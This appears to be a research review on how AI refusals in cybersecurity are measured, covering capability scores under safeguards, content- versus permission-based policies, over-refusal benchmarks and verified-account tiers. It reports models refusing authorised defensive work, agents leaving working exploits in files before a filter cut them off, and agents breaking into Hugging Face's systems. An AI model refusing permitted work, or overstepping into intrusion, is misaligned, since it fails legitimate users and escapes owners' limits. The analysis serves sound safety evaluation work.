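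Taken as measures of capability, these scores would make Fable 5 the weakest model in the study. Kassianik and colleagues rightly attribute its zero to a policy filter. The relationship is simple:

score = (1 − share refused) × success rate on the attempts that remain

Sol succeeded in all 11 of the attempts it did not refuse, but it might not have succeeded in the rest, since the tasks its safeguards allowed may have been unusually easy. Without refusals, its score could have been anywhere from 9.4% to 100%. For Fable 5, the range is 0% to 100%.

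Developers also test capability with the safeguards off, because safeguards can fail, a thief could copy the model, and the company may want to give trusted customers fuller access. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get from the product. A safety case needs both results, because a low score with safeguards on may come from a weak model or from a strong model behind a strict filter.

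The same study included a defensive test, in which agents searched security logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated attacks on a company. Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the available points, and refusals affected only five of its 93 attempts. Its safeguards evidently distinguish investigating a break-in from carrying one out. But they blocked every authorised break-in on Cybench, so there is no sign in the results that permission affects what they block.

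### The same request on three servers

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a way past a website's login page and prove that it worked.

| Setting | Who agreed to the attack | Right response | Evidence of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class exercise | The teacher who built the site | Help with the whole break-in | The target is inside the exercise's sandbox |
| Authorised test | The company that owns the site | Help, within the agreed limits | A contract that lists the systems and dates |
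| Stranger's server | Nobody | Refuse | None, or only the user's word |

The commands could be identical in all three cases, and the request might not show who owns the server. Permission can also end partway through a task. If the authorised tester's agent finds a connection to a supplier's network, its next command may be an intrusion even though its technique hasn't changed.

Biology has no close equivalent to the owner's consent, because a tested method for making a pathogen spread more easily is dangerous even if the person asking for it is honest. A laboratory may have approval for an experiment, but that approval does not prevent the instructions from being copied. An expert can therefore often tell from a biological request alone whether a model should refuse it.

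The user's identity matters in biology too, since Marshall and colleagues would let verified researchers get answers to some of the BioTIER prompts. But they want models to refuse the most dangerous prompts for nearly everyone. In cybersecurity, even a request for a complete working attack is routine for a penetration tester with a contract.

### The case for judging cyber requests by content

Some researchers think refusal decisions in cybersecurity should also rely on the content of the request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user's stated purpose is a poor basis for a decision because malicious users can lie about it. It gives an example of two requests for exactly the same actions, one of which had an openly malicious introduction. Three leading models refused one and complied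 with the other.

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, propose rating the technical substance of each request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer supplies
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for something like it

A developer can then write a policy in terms of these ratings. A strict policy might allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The ratings can also separate requests that look alike. For example, making a program start automatically on a Windows computer is common in ordinary administration and takes little expertise. Doing the same on a particular type of network device is rarer, takes more skill and could do more harm. Three established ways of classifying attacks put both requests in the same category.

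Developers already seem to restrict the most advanced cyber work by content. In tests described below, five leading models refused every request for a working attack, including attacks on practice targets. This is a serious objection to drawing a sharp contrast between the fields, and it holds for anonymous users. When a company cannot find out who owns a server, the content of the request is the best evidence it has for deciding whether to help.

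But a policy based on content uses it as a substitute for permission, so it will refuse some people who have permission. Linder and colleagues suggest looser limits for users who prove who they are. A company can demand more proof for more dangerous content. Their ratings also depend on judgement. Experts disagreed about how much skill one task required, and Linder and colleagues describe as highly subjective their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request. They also acknowledge that rating requests one at a time can miss harm that builds up over a series of them.

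### Open tests of refusal

A refusal test has to measure both how often a model helps attackers and how often it refuses to help defenders, because a model can avoid the first error by refusing every request and the second by refusing none.

*CyberSecEval 2* (2024), part of a series of test suites from Meta, measures how models respond to both harmful and harmless requests. One set of prompts asks for help with cyberattacks. The other contains harmless but borderline requests, on topics including cyberdefence. For example, people sometimes have legitimate reasons to scan a network for open connections. A model's false refusal rate is the share of these borderline requests that it declines. The rate was below 15% for several models, but 70% for codellama-70B.

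These results are old, but the method influenced later work. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, credits CyberSecEval 2 with formalising the trade-off between safety and usefulness that later sets adopted. The review also notes that CyberSecEval 2 reports no measure of agreement between raters. This is a weakness in a set of borderline requests, because security experts may disagree about whether a request is harmless.

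### What happened to student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 real prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every prompt came from an authorised defender, so in principle every refusal was an over-refusal.

The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. The two highest refusal rates were 43.8% for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure) and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models refused none of the log-analysis requests.

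The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words associated with attacks and 11.2% of the others. More surprisingly, they refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of permission, but only 11.6% of those that did not. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. A follow-up experiment on the same tasks suggests that mentioning permission also contributed to it. Campbell and colleagues think the models may have learned to treat such statements as a sign of deception.

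The study has several weaknesses:

- All three models date from 2024.
- A program identified refusals by looking for typical phrases, and it counted too many. In a sample of 200 responses, it labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%.
- The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack-related words and a sign of permission, probably rests on very few cases. The published percentages imply that only about ten prompts had both.

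The comparison between kinds of task is more convincing than the exact rates.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent example outside a competition. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work. It switched to openly available models that it could run itself.

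### One flaw, three requests

CyberDualEval is the most detailed of these tests. It makes three separate requests about each of 430 known flaws and CTF challenges: to find and explain a flaw in the code, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write a working attack.

Saebo and colleagues count all the explanations as safe and all the working attacks as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, because some only crash a program and others are nearly complete attacks. Three security researchers therefore rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would leave an attacker less work. Ratings of 1 and 2 count as safe. In total, there are 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

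The ratings seem to track danger. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was given a level 4 proof of concept, it produced a working attack in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 of 27 without one. But when two raters were compared, they gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, and in nearly 18% of comparisons one rater's score counted as safe and the other's as risky.

The study scores each model on refusal quality, which is the share of safe requests it accepts plus the share of risky ones it refuses, minus 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that treats every request alike scores 0.

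| Model or rule | Safe requests accepted | Risky requests refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain flaws and refuse everything else" | 73.3% | 100% | 0.733 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM 5.3 (openly available) | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Astra had the best result of the ten models, but a one-line rule that ignores the ratings does slightly better. Astra's safeguards apparently ignored the ratings too. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept, however harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted some, but it refused more of the safer ones (93.0%) than of the riskier ones (75.8%). The three openly available models each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests and completed about 60% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

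CyberDualEval also shows that results depend heavily on the definition of a harmful request. Fourteen of its tasks come from Cybench. An agent that breaks into one of those practice servers succeeds at a legitimate exercise under Cybench's rules, but under CyberDualEval's rules it complies with a request it should have refused. Both judgments are defensible, because CyberDualEval labels requests by the harm the answer could do if misused, while Cybench's tasks come with the server owner's permission.

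This affects how to read another of the study's experiments, in which the researchers added a purpose to the prompts, such as defence, education or a penetration test for a client. Three of the five models hardly changed. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate for safe requests fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests. The researchers count Terra's change as an error. Complying could be correct if the user really had a client's permission, but the model can't verify this from a sentence in a prompt.

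### Who refuses, and when

In CyberDualEval, only 28 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals came from the model itself. The other 99.5% came from the company's content filters or from an automatic switch to a different model. A refusal rate therefore mostly reflects how the product is set up rather than the model's own decisions, and the company can quickly change the filter without changing the model.

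A recorded refusal also does not prove that the model withheld anything. Nearly all of Astra's refusals were immediate, but Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before it was cut off. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra left a working proof of concept or attack in its files before the refusal. A test that records only the refusal would count all 12 as safe behaviour.

### Verified accounts

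Companies can resolve some of the conflict between content and permission by checking who their users are. Around 20 July 2026, the account that Kassianik and colleagues used passed the first tier of OpenAI's Trusted Verification, and they ran Cybench again a few days later. A higher tier gives access to a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

| Model | Score before | Score if every refused attempt had succeeded | Score after |
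|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 88.0% | 72.6% |

Sol's jump may be due to verification, but Kassianik and colleagues warn that the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the date also changed and OpenAI may have changed something else. Luna's drop in score supports their caution, since fewer refusals cannot explain it. All three models also lost more than 12 percentage points on the defensive test, where none of them had refused anything before. A better experiment would run a verified and an unverified account on the same day.

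Anthropic also gives approved security researchers fuller access, but these studies contain no similar before-and-after comparison for an Anthropic account.

Public refusal data therefore apply to one kind of customer at one time. Sol's 90.6% refusal rate on Cybench is useful to a student with an ordinary account but probably of little use to a verified security company. A published rate should come with the date, the type of account and the safeguards in force. Outsiders can't measure how the more permissive tiers behave unless they qualify for them, so much of the evidence on those tiers will stay with the companies that offer them.

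Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish who owns the target. A licensed penetration tester may have permission to attack one company's website but not another's. The most informative refusal test for a verified account would check whether the model stays within the agreed limits, and none of the tests described here does that.

### What a better refusal set would contain

An open set for cybersecurity could be modeled on the login request in the table above. Each technical request would appear several times with a different owner or set of permissions. The agent would need evidence of permission that it can check, such as a list of permitted systems supplied by the testing software, because relying on claims in the prompt would reward models for trusting users. The targets could all be made up, so the set would be about as safe to publish as Cybench. Some tasks should lead the agent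 to the edge of the permitted systems to see whether it stops.

A test of refusal would need to report how often the model refuses legitimate requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. It would also need to record whether the model or a filter refused, and any usable work produced before the refusal. Running the same tasks without safeguards would show which of the refused tasks the model could do. The set of requests would have to be fairly large. Measuring an over-refusal rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 legitimate requests, and comparing types of user or task takes that many for each type.

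Biology needs a different division between public and private prompts. A refusal test is safer than a capability test in one way, because it can record a refusal without an answer key. But the prompts may point to dangerous topics, and if the model complies, an expert has to judge whether its answer would help someone cause harm. Researchers could publish the harmless and borderline requests so that anyone could measure over-refusal. A trusted organisation could hold the dangerous ones and release only the refusal rates for each level of risk and type of user.

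The same division would suit chemistry. The public part could cover the safe storage, detection and disposal of toxic substances, and the private part could cover making them. In all three fields, developers could train a model to accept or refuse exactly the published requests, so whoever maintains the set would have to keep some requests unpublished and replace them regularly.
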